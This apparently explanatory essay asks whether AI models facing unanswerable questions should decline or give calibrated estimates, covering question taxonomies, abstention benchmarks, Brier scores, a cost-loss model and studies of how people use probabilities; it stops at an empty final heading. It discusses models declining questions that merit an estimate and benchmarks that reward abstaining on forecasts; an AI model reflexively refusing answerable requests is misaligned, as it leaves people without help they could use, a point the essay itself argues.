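# When a question has no known answer: should an AI model decline or give an estimate?

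## What kinds of question have no known answer?

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then write replies to whatever a person types. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known. People consult these models roughly as they would an encyclopedia or a well-read friend, and most of what they ask has an answer that somebody has already written down. Questions like the following do not:

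- Will the price of Bitcoin be higher in 30 days than it is today?
- Why does Acme Company want to acquire XYZ Corporation?
- Which animal sits on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy?
- Who is the best musician of all time?

All four questions come from people who test or design language models. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses the Bitcoin question as an example of one whose answer will arrive but can't be known beforehand. The Acme question appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. A few executives know the reasons for the takeover bid but have not announced them. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the trophy question as an example of a mistaken assumption, because the question assumes the ornament is an animal when it is a fruit-like design.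 The musician question comes from *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), and two people who agree on every fact about music can still disagree about the answer.

A model can either decline to answer any of these questions or give an estimate. If it declines, it gives no answer and no estimate, saying for example "I don't know" or "this cannot be known". An estimate is a best guess given with its uncertainty, as a probability, a range or a hedged statement. An estimate about a future event is called a forecast. Which response serves the person better depends a good deal on why the answer is unknown.

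### Unknown to whom?

A question that nobody can answer is different from one that a particular model can't answer, though the two are easy to confuse. A model may misname the third person to walk on the Moon, for example, but any encyclopedia has the name. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research on what models know, defines this difference formally. It treats a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs covering all the ways of asking for the same fact. If people know the fact but the model gives the right answer too low a probability under every wording, the fact is unknown to that model only. If no such pairs exist, because no human knows the answer, it is unknown to every model. The survey also has a category in between for facts that a model can produce under some wordings but not others, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model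 lacks the fact.

Some people know Acme's motives, so a strict reading of the definition groups them with the Moon landing, as something this particular model doesn't know. But a web search can answer only the Moon landing question. It seems better to distinguish three situations: the answer is public but the model lacks it, somebody knows the answer but hasn't made it public, or nobody knows it. In the first situation, the model should look up the answer if it has the tools. In the other two, it can only estimate or decline.

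Some evidence suggests that models confuse their own limits with defects in the question. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions. The models had to answer each question, label it as ambiguous or missing necessary information, or label it as sound but beyond their ability. Their use of each label was scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores for catching the right cases without false alarms. On knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 at recognizing defective questions and 29.0 at recognizing those beyond its ability. On mathematical problems, the largest model in the Qwen3 family scored 84.8 at recognizing its limits, while the version that reasons at length before replying scored 0.0, even though it solved slightly more of the problems. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for hard reasoning leaves a model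 with a strong expectation that a solution exists, so when it fails to find one, it labels the question defective. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

### Three tests

After excluding gaps in the model's own knowledge, we can separate most of the remaining cases with three tests: whether a definite answer exists, whether anyone knows it, and whether the question will ever be settled. A question is settled when the true answer becomes known and people can score earlier estimates against it.

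| Kind of question | Example | Does a definite answer exist? | Does anyone hold it? | Will it be settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future event | Will Bitcoin be higher in 30 days? | Not yet | No | Yes, on a known date |
| Private fact | Why does Acme want XYZ? | Yes | Yes, a few people | Only if they disclose it |
| Lost fact | What did Aristotle and Alexander the Great mainly discuss at their first private dinner? | Yes | No | Almost certainly not |
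| Unsolved scientific problem | Is there a physics theory that explains everything? | Usually | No | Perhaps, at no known date |
| Historical counterfactual | What if the US had lost its War of Independence? | Doubtful | No | No |
| Thing that does not exist | Which animal is on the Wimbledon trophy? | No | No | Anyone can check the assumption now |
| Dispute about taste or values | Who is the best musician? | Not until people agree on a standard | No | No |

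Some of the table's entries are rough. The "yes" for Acme is generous, because five directors can vote for the same takeover for five different reasons. The historical counterfactual is marked "doubtful" because philosophers disagree about whether such questions have true answers.

A question can also move from one row to another. A private fact becomes a lost one when the last person who knew it dies, and some mathematical problems that had been open for decades have recently been solved. Questions about future events move most predictably, but a model can miss the change because its training text stops at some date. It may treat an election held after that date as a future event even though the result is widely known.

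The most important test for choosing between estimating and declining is whether a definite answer exists or will exist. If it does, a probability can be right or wrong about it, even if nobody ever finds out. The claim "There is a 60% chance that the animal is a lion" fails this test because there is no definite answer to which animal it is.

### How researchers and OpenAI have sorted the same questions

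Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, built a dataset called Known-Unknown Questions. They gave paid online workers a category and some examples, asked them to write a question and explain why it has no known answer, and had three workers vote on the result. That yielded 3,437 questions in six categories:

- Future unknown (659 questions): "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?"
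- Unsolved problem (437): whether a physics theory can explain everything.
- Controversial (676): "How do you describe happiness?"
- False assumption (520): which city would host the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't won the vote.
- Counterfactual (568): what would have happened if the US had lost its War of Independence.
- Ambiguous (577): "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?"

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset built from questions people had posted on sites such as Quora. Three analysts reviewed 2,858 of these questions and kept the 1,032 that all three judged unanswerable. The researchers drew up five categories from a random sample of 100 unanswerable questions: completely subjective questions (27%), questions without scientific consensus (25%), philosophical questions (23%), "imagination" (15%) and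 "too many variables" (10%).

OpenAI's list, by contrast, tells a model when to express uncertainty, so it includes the model's own failings. The October 2025 text lists five causes of uncertainty: limits of knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear user intent, "inherent world limitations", and predictions of future states.

| Kind of question | Amayuelas and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | OpenAI |
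|---|---|---|---|
| Future event | Future unknown | Imagination | Predictions of future states |
| Private fact | No category | No category | Inherent world limitations |
| Unsolved problem | Unsolved problem | No scientific consensus | Not named |
| Historical counterfactual | Counterfactual | No category | Inherent world limitations |
| Thing that does not exist | False assumption | No category | Not named |
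| Taste or values | Controversial | Completely subjective | Outside the list: the model frames its reply as opinion |
| Missing detail | Ambiguous | Too many variables | User intent or instructions |
| This model's own gap | No category | No category | Knowledge or reasoning limits; outdated information |

Neither dataset has a category for private facts, although people often ask about other people's motives. OpenAI groups private facts with historical counterfactuals as cases where the nature of the world rules out a definitive answer. The two have little in common by the three tests, because somebody at Acme could reveal the private fact tomorrow, but nobody can ever observe what would have happened if America had lost the war. OpenAI's 2025 list omits false assumptions, though the company's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that clarifies how models should handle them.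 *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) adds a category the others omit, structurally impossible questions, such as a request to divide a number by zero, where the rules of arithmetic are enough to show that no answer exists. It has no category for questions about the future.

The examples do not always fit neatly into their categories either. The Olympics question is a counterfactual as well as a false assumption. SelfAware's example of missing scientific consensus is the question of whether we are alone in the universe "or will we discover alien life at some point", and the second half is a forecast. One of its questions with "too many variables" concerns John, who earns 6 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding, and asks how long the money will last if he spends 3 or 5 dollars a week. His 24 dollars would last eight weeks at 3 dollars a week and a little under five weeks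 at 5 dollars a week. The question has no single answer, but "about five to eight weeks" is a good reply. Most people who ask the watermelon question would also accept a range.

These labels carry over into later tests. Ren and colleagues took their unanswerable knowledge questions from SelfAware and classified them all as ambiguous or lacking information. But a clear question that science has not solved is neither ambiguous nor lacking information, and a model that classified it as beyond its abilities would arguably deserve credit.

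The four classifications here all include questions about the future, but none separates events that someone could estimate fairly well from events that nobody could. Whether Helsinki will get snow next January is uncertain, for example, but an estimate would help someone packing for a trip more than being told that it cannot be known. Amayuelas and colleagues describe future questions as ones "we cannot know". Yin and colleagues put the fastest form of transport in 2050 under people's imaginations of the future. OpenAI, more mildly, calls future outcomes "inherently uncertain". Deng and colleagues adopted four classes of unknown question, including "futuristic", because earlier classifications shared them.

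*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of such tests, kept the future questions from Known-Unknown Questions as ones where a model should abstain, but dropped the counterfactuals because the user might want a speculative answer. It counts answers that express uncertainty as abstaining, so a well-hedged forecast could still pass. Even so, judging questions by whether they can ever be settled supports the opposite choice, because time will show whether a forecast was any good, which can never happen for a guess about the lost war.

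### Chance and missing information

The idea that the future is unanswerable draws on an older distinction between two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Whether a coin will land heads or tails is a matter of chance, while whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" is a matter of missing information. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

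Aggarwal uses this distinction to argue that most abstention tests measure the wrong thing for questions like the Bitcoin one. Supplying the missing fact makes an ordinary unanswerable question answerable, but he says no search can do the same for a coin flip or a short-term price movement.

Most real questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes a coin that somebody has just handed you. You do not know whether it is fair. You could find out by flipping it a thousand times, but the next flip would still be random. An election three months away is more like this coin than one you know is fair, because better polling would remove some of the uncertainty, but not all of it.

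The boundary between chance and missing information also depends on what the analysis treats as knowable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its fall better than chance, so what looked like chance becomes missing information. Researchers disagree, too, about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) uses a case like this to show that one school of thought would call your epistemic uncertainty maximal, because the two possibilities disagree completely, while another would call it minimal, because so few possibilities remain.

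This distinction matters less than one might expect to a person who wants an estimate. *It's all in your head* (2026), following the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, treats a probability as a rational degree of belief, whatever the source of the doubt. A model can therefore give 50% for the coin and 50% for *kichwa*, and the two figures mean the same thing. The distinction does affect what to do next, because looking something up may improve the estimate for *kichwa* but cannot improve the one for the coin.

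### How to tell a good estimate from a bad one

Unless it is 0% or 100%, a probability is never simply right or wrong about a single event, so people judge probabilities over many claims. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability will be true.

A sensible starting point for an estimate is the base rate, which is how often something happened in a relevant group of past cases. If it rained on 30% of days in past Aprils, 30% is a reasonable forecast for a day next April if you know nothing else about it. Someone who forecasts 30% for every April day will be well calibrated if the pattern holds, but won't distinguish wet days from dry ones. That skill, called discrimination, is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate the cases that happen from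 those that don't.

The Brier score combines both in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not, and lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

If it happens, (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; if it does not, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and Aggarwal uses that score as the baseline a model has to beat. The April forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, a small improvement that requires only a count of past days.

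All of this arithmetic requires a known outcome. The Bitcoin question will have one in 30 days, and the Acme question may have one if a director talks. The question about Aristotle's dinner never will, so we can judge a model's estimate only by its reasoning or by the model's record on similar questions that did get an answer.

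## When is a probability worth more than "I don't know"?

The Brier score measures a forecaster's accuracy, but not whether a particular person would be better off hearing the forecast or "I don't know". That depends on what the person can do about the event and how much doing it would cost. Meteorologists work this out with the cost-loss model, which Richardson traces to the early twentieth century in *Predictability and economic value*.

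### The cost-loss model

Imagine someone who sells cakes from an outdoor stall every day in April. Hiring a canopy costs an amount C, whether or not it rains. If it rains and there is no canopy, the stallholder loses cakes worth L. When the probability of rain is q, going without the canopy costs qL on average, so hiring it saves money whenever qL is greater than C, or in other words when

q > C/L.

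If the canopy costs $20 and the cakes are worth $100, the stallholder should hire it whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. The losses do not have to be in money. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) scores carrying an umbrella on a dry day as −1 and going without one on a wet day as −3, so the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 25%.

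Because the threshold differs from person to person, a probability can help people whom a plain yes or no would mislead. If the chance of rain is 25%, "no" is the best single guess, but the stallholder should still hire the $20 canopy. Richardson compared the two kinds of forecast using predictions of rain made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. The yes-or-no forecasts were no use to anyone whose C/L was below about 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from the same forecasting centre helped a much wider range of people, as long as each of them acted at their own threshold. (When a model may give only a single answer or none, it needs a threshold of its own, which depends on the payoffs for being right, being wrong and abstaining.)

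### Three replies to the same question

Suppose it rains on 30% of April days, the stallholder knows this, and every morning they ask an AI model whether it will rain.

If the model always replies "I don't know", the stallholder can use only the base rate. Since 30% is above the 20% threshold, the best policy is to hire the canopy every day for $20. Never hiring it would cost $30 a day on average.

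Now suppose the model gives calibrated forecasts, saying 10% on 60% of days and 60% on the other 40%. The stallholder goes without the canopy on the "10%" days, losing $10 on average, and hires it on the "60%" days:

0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $20 = $14 a day.

Perfect forecasts would cut the cost to $6 a day, because the stallholder would hire the canopy only on the 30% of days when it rained. So any forecast could save at most $14 a day, and the calibrated model saves $6, or 43% of that. Richardson measures a forecast's value by this percentage.

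An overconfident model might say the same two things equally often, when in fact it rains on 25% of its "10%" days and on 37.5% of its "60%" days. The overall rate of rain is still 30%. A stallholder who believes the model will do exactly what they did before, but going without the canopy now loses $25 on average:

0.6 × $25 + 0.4 × $20 = $23 a day.

That is $3 a day more than the stallholder would have paid if the model had said "I don't know" every morning.

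The same thing can happen in medicine. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, note that a miscalibrated risk model has been called "clinically harmful" if using it is worse than treating every patient or treating none. They would also apply the label to a model that beats both policies but would do much better after correction. That broader definition makes sense for a developer who can still fix the model. But for choosing between giving an estimate and declining, the relevant comparison is with treating everyone or no one, because people fall back on those policies when they have no estimate.

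Whether a forecast helps also depends on the price of the canopy. The table gives the average daily cost for stallholders who differ only in the price they face.

| Price of canopy | "I don't know" | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $20 | $20 | $14 | $23 |
| $30 | $30 | $18 | $27 |
| $50 | $30 | $26 | $35 |
| $80 | $30 | $30 | $30 |

A forecast has value only if at least one of the possible forecasts would change what the person does. When the canopy costs $5, the threshold is 5%, so the stallholder should hire it whether the forecast is 10% or 60%, and would have hired it without a forecast. Even a calibrated forecast is worth nothing at that price. At $80, neither forecast is high enough to justify hiring the canopy.

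The $30 row is more surprising, because the overconfident model helps there. Its stated probabilities of 10% and 60% are badly wrong, but they fall on the same sides of the 30% threshold as the true rates of 25% and 37.5%, so the stallholder makes the right choice on both kinds of day. At $20 the stallholder should hire the canopy every day, and at $50 they should never hire it. At both prices, a stallholder who trusts the exaggerated numbers wrongly treats the two kinds of day differently.

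### What makes a forecast useful

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which help to explain these results. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, calls them reliability, resolution and uncertainty. In the terms used here,

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

To calculate the parts, first group the forecasts by the probability stated. The calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event actually happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's actual rate and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus itself, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and no forecaster can change it. For the overconfident model, the first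 two parts are:

Calibration error: 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.10)² + 0.4 × (0.375 − 0.60)² ≈ 0.034

Discrimination: 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.30)² + 0.4 × (0.375 − 0.30)² ≈ 0.004

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Calibrated model | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident model | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

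The overconfident model's forecasts contain a little information, since it rains somewhat more often on its "60%" days. But its calibration error is about nine times as large as its discrimination. Its score of 0.24 is still better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so a test with that baseline would pass a model that costs the stallholder $3 a day. The base rate is harder to beat, and is a better baseline for anyone who already knows it.

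Calibration makes it safe to take a probability at face value. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains this using "swap regret", the amount a person could have gained by consistently replacing one of their actions with another. The stallholder who trusts the overconfident model has a swap regret of $3 a day, because hiring the canopy on the "10%" days as well would have cut the bill from $23 to $20. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on them at face value has any swap regret, whatever their costs and choices. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) adds that the swap regret equals what the person would gain if someone corrected the forecasts, which here means changing 10% and 60% to 25% and 37.5%.

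However, the calibrated forecaster who always says 30% still leaves the stallholder paying $20 a day. Perdomo and Recht, whom Höltgen quotes, argue that calibration "doesn't mean much" beyond giving people a shared interpretation of the numbers. Höltgen replies that if two forecasters discriminate equally well, people will make better decisions with the calibrated one. The example supports him, since correcting the overconfident model would save the stallholder $3 a day without improving its discrimination. But it also lends some support to Perdomo and Recht, because the corrected model would be no better for this stallholder than "I don't know". Calibration keeps users from losing money by trusting the forecasts, and any further saving has to come from discrimination.

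### One score for many users

A model's developer usually can't know every user's costs, but can use the Brier score, which amounts to an average over users. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes a graph of the loss at every possible cost ratio for people who take the forecasts at face value. The area under the curve is the Brier score. Richardson also finds that the improvement in Brier score over the base rate matches the total benefit to a group of users whose C/L ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If canopy prices were spread evenly from $0 to $100, the calibrated model would save the average stallholder $3 a day and the overconfident one would cost them $1.50.

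Real users are probably not spread so evenly. Richardson lists ratios from earlier studies, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. All are low, because precautions tend to cost much less than the disasters they guard against. In 2017, Assel and colleagues objected that the Brier score gives weight to cost ratios no clinician would find plausible. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) discusses this objection and proposes a version of the score that averages only over a chosen range of ratios.

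This matters most for rare events. Richardson studied forecasts of more than 20 millimetres of rain in a day, which happened on about 2% of occasions. The forecasts achieved only 6% of the possible improvement over the base rate, as measured by the Brier score. Yet they delivered about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts to the users they suited best, whose precautions cost very little compared with the loss. A model might therefore score barely better than the base rate on average and still be well worth consulting about an unlikely disaster.

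### Why free information can still do harm

The overconfident model seems to contradict a well-known result in decision theory, that free information can never make an ideal decision maker worse off on average. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one source of information as more informative than another if it lets a decision maker achieve everything the other does, in every decision problem. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that someone with the more informative source can imitate the other by ignoring or scrambling some of what they hear. A model that says "I don't know" every morning provides no information about the weather. Any forecast is at least as informative as that, so hearing one could never make an ideal stallholder worse off on average.

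There is also a direct proof, published by I. J. Good in 1967, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. The idea is that somebody who decides before hearing the forecast must choose one action for every day, while somebody who waits can choose the best action for each forecast. With the calibrated model and a $20 canopy:

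Decide first: the smaller of $20 and $30 = $20

Listen first: 0.6 × (the smaller of $20 and $10) + 0.4 × (the smaller of $20 and $60) = $14

Hearing the forecast before choosing can never be worse than choosing without it, because the person could still choose the same action every time. The two are equally good only when one action is best whatever the forecast, as with the $5 canopy.

The overconfident model costs the stallholder $3 a day only because the stallholder doesn't know how unreliable its forecasts are. Suppose someone intercepts the calibrated model's forecasts and, three times out of four, replaces the forecast with a slip drawn from a hat that holds six slips marked "10%" and four marked "60%". The chance of rain on a day marked "10%" is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%, and on a day marked "60%" it is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 30% = 37.5%. These are exactly the overconfident model's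 results. A stallholder who knew about the hat would read "10%" as 25%, hire the canopy every day and pay $20, no more than with "I don't know".

The theorem therefore assumes that people know how much to trust what they hear, which is probably the assumption that fails most often when someone asks a model a question. To correct for overconfidence, a user needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, suggest that users of weather forecasts could check after a season whether the forecasts had helped them. Höltgen calculates that if a large body of forecasts is 20 percentage points too high on average, no more than about 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 would make the error look smaller than 5 points. A developer can collect 500 forecasts with known outcomes, which a person asking about one election can't do.

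Even a long record of forecasts is hard to evaluate if the model never states the same probability twice. Bairaktari and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would then appear to leave people with regrets, because each probability has only one outcome and, in hindsight, there was always a better choice. They propose that users round the forecasts and act on the rounded figures, so that each figure can be compared with many outcomes.

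A good overall record can also be misleading. Höltgen points out that calibration has to hold among cases where the same thing is at stake. Suppose a model gives a probability of 10% equally often for medical and sporting questions, and the event happens in 18% of the medical cases and 2% of the sporting ones. Its 10% forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, but someone who ought to act on any medical risk above 15% would rely on the 10% forecast and fail to act.

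Skyrms spells out several other assumptions behind the theorem. The decision maker must be certain that they will update their beliefs correctly and then choose the best action, which people don't always do. Getting the information must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms's example comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. A forecast can also change the situation. If millions of people read a popular model's forecast that a bank would probably fail, their withdrawals might bring the bank down. Finally, the information must be free. A forecast that saves $6 a day isn't worth having if getting it takes $10 worth of the stallholder's time.

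The theorem also assumes that people's beliefs are precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Someone has an imprecise belief if, for example, they can say only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. The theorem may therefore not apply to questions about politics or other people's motives, where few of us have an exact probability in mind.

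The cost-loss model also assumes that the person cares only about the average cost over many occasions. Someone who can't afford to lose $100 even once should hire the canopy whenever there is any chance of rain, so neither the 10% nor the 60% forecast would help them. Richardson acknowledges this and suggests replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person. A ruinous loss then counts for more than its dollar amount, so the person should take precautions at a lower probability.

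### What the person already knows

So far the stallholder has known the base rate. Many people who ask a model a question know either more or less than that, which changes how useful an estimate is to them.

Some people know more than the base rate. A stallholder who can tell the 10% days from the 60% days by looking at the sky already pays $14, so the calibrated model saves them nothing. Siegert warns that the base rate is often a poor benchmark for this reason, and that the benchmark should include any trend or seasonal pattern that is easy to spot. He tested forecasts of European summer temperatures made one to three months ahead. After a small correction, their average error score was about 0.08 degrees lower than that of the long-run record of past summers, but only about 0.04 degrees lower than that of a simple prediction based on the previous summer's temperature. Similarly, someone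 who has followed an election closely may gain little from a model that only repeats what the polls show.

Some people don't know the base rate. A newcomer to the town might think it rains on only 10% of April days, so they never hire the $20 canopy and lose $30 a day on average. If they ask the model about tomorrow and get "I don't know", they will keep losing $30 a day. If they learn from it that rain falls on about 30% of April days, they will start hiring the canopy and pay $20 a day. That saves them $10 a day, more than the $6 that the calibrated model's daily forecasts save someone who already knows the base rate. The model can provide this saving even if it can't tell one April day from another. Even the overconfident model would help the newcomer, cutting their average cost from $30 a day to $23.

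## What do people do with a stated probability, a hedge or a refusal?

Real people may not compare each forecast with a threshold and act on the result, as the imaginary stallholder does. Much of the evidence comes from weather forecasting. In *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a review for Britain's Met Office, Mylne (2023) notes that professionals in the field often treat "people don't understand probabilities" as a known fact.

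### Salting the roads

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, stated their conclusion in the title of a 2012 paper, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. In a similar experiment, described in LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), 304 students each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter days. Every day they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, and they earned real money for playing well. Under the cost-loss model, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

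All four groups saw a forecast of the overnight low, and the first saw only that. The second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and the third saw it as a number of days out of 100. The fourth got computer advice to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. LeClerc calculated how much more each person's decisions would cost on average than the best possible decisions.

| Shown with the temperature | Extra cost per day | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
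|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | $330 | 2.14 |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), the percentage saved people $107 a day compared with the temperature alone. That is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ), a large effect for a few added words. Anyone who always followed the computer's advice would have had no extra cost, yet the group that received it did not do significantly better than the group given only the temperature. Giving people both the advice and the uncertainty estimate worked no better than giving them the estimate alone.

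LeClerc also tested less accurate forecasts. For half of the days, he raised the average error from about 3°F to 6.5°F while keeping the percentages calibrated. The extra cost rose from $140 to $521 a day for people given only a temperature, and from $91 to $355 for people who also saw a percentage, so the percentage reduced the losses but didn't prevent them. However, these figures all come from students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among students who started with the less accurate ones, the format made no significant difference to their decisions, even after the forecasts improved. Calibrated percentages may therefore do little for someone whose first experience of a forecaster was poor.

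The students did not reason like the stallholder either. Of the 226 whose strategies LeClerc classified, two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. The few who reported a cut-off as a percentage put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the correct 17%. This mattered most on days when the chance of freezing was only a little above 17%. People who saw a percentage left the roads unsalted on 65% of those days, compared with 51% for people who saw only a temperature. The people who saw a percentage also wasted less salt on days just below the threshold, and did better overall. But a low number can reassure people who ought to take precautions, which is a concern when a model answers questions about unlikely disasters.

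Later reviews support stronger conclusions than one student experiment could. Ripberger and colleagues (2022) identified 327 relevant studies for *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, and concluded that ordinary people can use well-presented probabilities and generally make better decisions with them. According to Mylne's summary, nearly all the studies they reviewed found better decisions, more trust or better understanding when forecasts gave probabilities instead of a single definite prediction.

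The weather research gives good reason to prefer a probability to a confident single answer, such as "the low will be 35°F," when the forecaster can't be that sure. It is much less informative about whether a probability is better than no answer, because a forecaster who says "I don't know" claims nothing.

### Ranges, vague warnings and trust

People might stop trusting a model that admits doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 participants in total, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others saw the figure with either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence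 saying it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the four experiments pooled together, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell slightly with the warning (0.21). The researchers then ran an experiment on the live *BBC News* website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain, but had no detectable effect on their trust in it or in the statisticians.

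A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that admitting uncertainty without quantifying it reduced trust more than giving a range did. That reaction seems reasonable, because "somewhat higher or lower" could mean a thousand people or half a million. Readers learn that the figure may be off, but not by how much.

By contrast, people saw a number with a very light hedge, such as "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", as no more uncertain than the number alone. A model that adds "around" to a number has probably not conveyed any uncertainty to its reader.

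People also paid little attention to how wide a range was. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others, but this did not significantly change how uncertain participants thought the number was. Most people don't know whether an error of 70,000 is large for an unemployment figure. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* reports that people did respond to width when temperature forecasts were drawn as a spread of dots. They made more cautious decisions when the spread was wider and when they read that the forecasters were less sure, though the spread had the larger effect.

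The unemployment and migration figures in these experiments describe the present or the past, so the results may not fully apply to forecasts. Keeping people's trust is good only if the number is reliable.

### How likely is "likely"?

A model can say that something is likely or possible instead of giving a number, but people attach very different numbers to the same word. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports what three common terms meant to 19 professional avalanche forecasters and 112 users of their forecasts in Scotland.

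| Term | Forecasters' average | Users' average | Forecasters' lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 23% | 28% | 2% to 50% |
| Likely | 48% | 50% | 8% to 64% |
| Very likely | 72% | 72% | 28% to 90% |

Individuals used the words very differently, even though the averages of the two groups match well. One professional's "very likely" meant 28%, well below the 50% another meant by "possible". If someone tells the cake seller that rain is "likely" but means 8%, the seller will hire a $20 canopy they don't need.

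People also interpret the same phrase differently depending on context. In Mylne's summary of the weather research, a person who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1% to 5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10% to 15%. Ripberger and colleagues recommend always putting a number next to the word, as in "possible (20% chance)". People who are less comfortable with numbers can use the word, and everyone else can see what probability it stands for.

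Language models learned words for probability from human text and mostly use them as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate 11 such expressions from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, models and people ranked the expressions in the same order and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. People are split on that word, with some placing it near 0 and others near 50.

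Models also gave higher numbers than people to both "likely" and "unlikely", by an average of roughly five points. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may therefore picture a somewhat smaller risk than the model associates with the word. This gap is small compared with the disagreement among the avalanche forecasters, but it is consistently in the same direction, so it would not average out over many conversations.

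Petridis and colleagues also tested how models choose words for probabilities. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching expression, and later asked the model what number that expression meant. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered within 4.5 points of the original number, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 within 6.6. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. For those four, putting a probability into words loses most of whatever information the model had.

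### Hedges from AI models

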